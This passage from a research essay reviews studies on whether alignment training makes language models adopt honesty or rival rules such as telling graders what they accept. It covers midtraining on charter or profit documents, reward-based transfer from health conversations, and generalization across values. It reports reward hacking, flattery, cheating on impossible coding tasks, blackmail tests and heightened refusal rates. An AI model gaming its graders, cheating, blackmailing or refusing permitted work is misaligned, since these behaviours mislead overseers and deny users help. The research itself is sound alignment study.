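| **Honesty fits better** | Honesty throughout | Rival first, honesty later |
| **Both fit equally well** | Honesty throughout | Rival throughout |
| **Honesty fits worse** | Honesty first, rival later | Rival throughout |

More training helps in only one of the six cases and harms in only one. If honesty is more complex and fits worse, no length of training produces it.

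If all the work a model reviewed in training deserved approval, approving everything would score as well as judging honestly, and training would favor it because it is simpler. The policy "say whatever the grader will accept" is harder to rule out. It scores as well as honesty if graders never make mistakes, and better if they make predictable ones.

### When the data fit two motives

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) created such a tie on purpose. Alignment midtraining means continuing pre-training on documents about how an AI should behave, before fine-tuning begins. Their models worked as dispatchers who assign crews to trading ships. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both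 motives led to the same choice.

When the motives later conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had been trained on profit documents. Earlier training can therefore determine which of two equally supported motives a model follows. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on unrelated documents followed the charter only 22% of the time, perhaps because comparing prices is simpler than applying the charter.

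The researchers then replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit over the charter. The larger model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they also varied the amount of midtraining:

| Tokens of midtraining | Followed the charter after ambiguous examples only | Followed the charter when 2% of examples favored profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
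| 1 million | 18% | 7% |
| 5 million | 39% | 7% |
| 19 million | 49% | 9% |
| 50 million | 65% | 9% |

More midtraining made a large difference when the two motives fit equally well and almost none when profit fit better. The loss-complexity tradeoff makes this less surprising. A rule that is wrong on 2% of examples has a loss of at least 0.098 per example, or about 800 over the whole set, so the charter solution would need an LLC about 89 lower than the profit solution to compensate. Contrary examples had a weaker effect in the other direction, since the larger model with profit documents still chose profit 46% of the time after training with 2% contrary examples. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

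The charter also had only a partial effect on rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't require. Charter midtraining raised the use of two such rules from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. In a second experiment using an invented programming language, models followed the rules missing from fine-tuning less and less as fine-tuning went on. The second experiment is the more direct evidence that further training on part of a set of rules can make models follow the rest less, though the fine-tuning sets had at most 1,024 examples.

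### Whether midtrained values survive reasoning training

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues found much stronger effects from similar documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. When stories and articles about well-behaved AIs made up about 1% of the training data, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, models prompted to behave well chose the misaligned action 34% of the time if trained without the documents and 9% if trained with them.

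In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI then tried the same documents on a model the size of its o4-mini. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs (roughly 340 million tokens), a second trained on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

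On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the two midtrained models scored about the same on all but two tests. The model midtrained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail test, and the one midtrained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both midtrained models scored at least as well as the model without midtraining, so the documents may have helped mainly by making the subject of alignment more prominent. On tests where the model acts with tools, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

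OpenAI varied neither the number of documents nor the length of the later training. It did score checkpoints during reinforcement learning, and scores improved on every conversational test except blackmail as the run went on, even though the run contained no safety training. However, OpenAI did not control for the models' awareness of being tested, which can also improve scores.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the benefits of midtraining Anthropic's models on documents about Claude's constitution did persist through reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it rewarded the same values as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded only reasoning. The documents and the models also differed, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

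### Beneficial behavior learned in one domain

In a second OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded good behavior directly. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, and graders rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model trained on only the usual data with the same amount of computation, this model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and beneficial behavior, by 9.1 percentage points on average, and significantly worse on three.

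In a stricter test of transfer, all the replacement conversations were about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its average score across all 19 rose by 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, so it still cheated a lot. It did significantly worse on one of the 19 tests, and its improvement on a general test of misalignment was too small to distinguish from chance.

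The grading criteria mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the twelve-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten tests they examined improved significantly. This fits the case analysis, where the same examples can favor honesty or a rival to honesty, depending on what graders reward.

Greater caution may explain part of the improvement. The model trained in all twelve domains refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. On tests built from real user conversations, its average gain was 3.6 points, well below its overall gain of 9.1.

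This study didn't vary the length of training either. The researchers plotted scores throughout each run, but a rising curve within one run can't show whether the model would learn what its graders miss if it trained for much longer.

### What each remedy would change

Broader training data can favor honesty over rivals that fit the original data equally well. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post from January 2026, suggests adding new kinds of decisions, such as whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control, and varying the context of each decision. New decisions provide cases where honesty and its rivals lead to different answers, so honesty can fit better. Varied contexts make incidental cues less useful for predicting the reward. A small share of such examples can be enough, as it was for Langosco and colleagues' coin-seeking agents.

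Kutasov and colleagues' results support using varied data. They wanted to stop a model from taking unethical actions, such as blackmail, when these would serve its goal. Training on about 30 million tokens of situations very similar to the test, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced the rate of such actions only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of advice to users facing their own dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like situations with these explanations. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behavior.

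But broader data help only if graders judge the new cases correctly. If graders flatter novelists and painters as well as poets, broader data reinforce flattery. According to the forum post, training can also backfire if developers train a system to seek power and then train it to conclude that it is a harmless assistant. If the system reasons well, it may decide that this conclusion is mistaken.

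The timing of alignment data affects what a model has already learned when later training begins. In the Bayesian account, earlier training acts like a prior, so it can permanently decide between rules that fit the later data equally well, but it can only delay a switch to a rule that fits better. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found a difference of this kind. Models that had learned compassion for animals in midtraining lost some of it when trained for helpfulness but kept it when trained on code. OpenAI's result fits this account less well, because it is not obvious why training on mathematics and code would make the models lose what they had learned from the documents.

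There are arguments for both early and late alignment data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds reflections on values to about 10% of pre-training documents, on the grounds that pre-training covers far more contexts than later stages. But Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well after fine-tuning as adding them throughout. The misalignment rate was 15.2% with late insertion and 13.2% with insertion throughout, and late insertion used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Alignment data can also come too late, since *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning generally sets a model's values and that later preference training rarely changes them.

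The order of training data can matter even when the total amount doesn't change. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compared a constant 40% share of misaligned data with a share that rose from 5% to 80%. After fine-tuning on aligned data, the two models wrote similar text, but the model trained with the rising share had more selectively aligned internal representations.

Stopping training early helps only if honesty is simpler than the rival rule and fits the training data worse. If honesty is more complex and fits better, stopping early leaves the model with the cruder rule. A model also has many values, each with its own rival rules, so no single stopping point is likely to suit all of them. Early stopping often prevented emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, but those models already behaved well before the harmful training.

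Choosing a checkpoint by tests outside the training distribution can find a good solution that training passed through, although it doesn't change what training favors. Wen and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3 checkpoints suggests the choice can matter a great deal. The tests must include cases where the rules give different answers, such as bad poems that graders have not praised. They must also measure what the model does, because Baines and colleagues' charter-trained models endorsed the charter in conversation at about the same rate whether or not they still followed it.

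Developers also need to keep these tests separate from training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations similar to the blackmail test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The test then no longer revealed the broader problem.

### Situations that no training set covers

The main objection to relying on coverage is that developers can't anticipate every situation. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own methods. A conditional policy can behave well in every training environment and differently elsewhere, and adding environments still leaves some situations uncovered. The most important situations may also be the hardest to include, because today's models can't do the things that would make a future system dangerous.

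Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare this with the history of steam engines. Engineers built them by trial and error, but accidents followed as pressures and temperatures rose, and safety came to require a theory of heat. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect AI to need a similar theory of how data shape what a network learns. They also consider the opposing view that trial and error will still be enough, as it has been for improving capabilities.

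The health experiment supports that opposing view, since training in one domain improved behavior in others that the added data did not cover. Such transfer would make complete coverage unnecessary. But the tests were all ones developers had already thought of, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tests may depend on the same underlying tendency toward honesty.

### Values that are not single rules

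The case analysis treats honesty as one rule with a definite complexity, but a network may not represent it that way. Baines and colleagues' models followed some parts of a charter but not others. According to the forum post, probably no one knows what it means for a complex system such as a language model to have a true goal. If honesty is a collection of separate habits, each habit has its own rivals, and longer training could strengthen some habits while eroding others.

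The evidence suggests values are partly connected. Across OpenAI's models, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only about 0.11 between scores on different alignment tests. A single factor explained 28% of the variation, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each changed the model's behavior on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would promote the other (correlation 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the values was a better predictor (correlation 0.45).

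A value can therefore change even when no grader rewards the change. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic also made them more sycophantic and error-prone. Even if developers corrected every grader who rewards flattery, training for warmth could still make models flatter users more.
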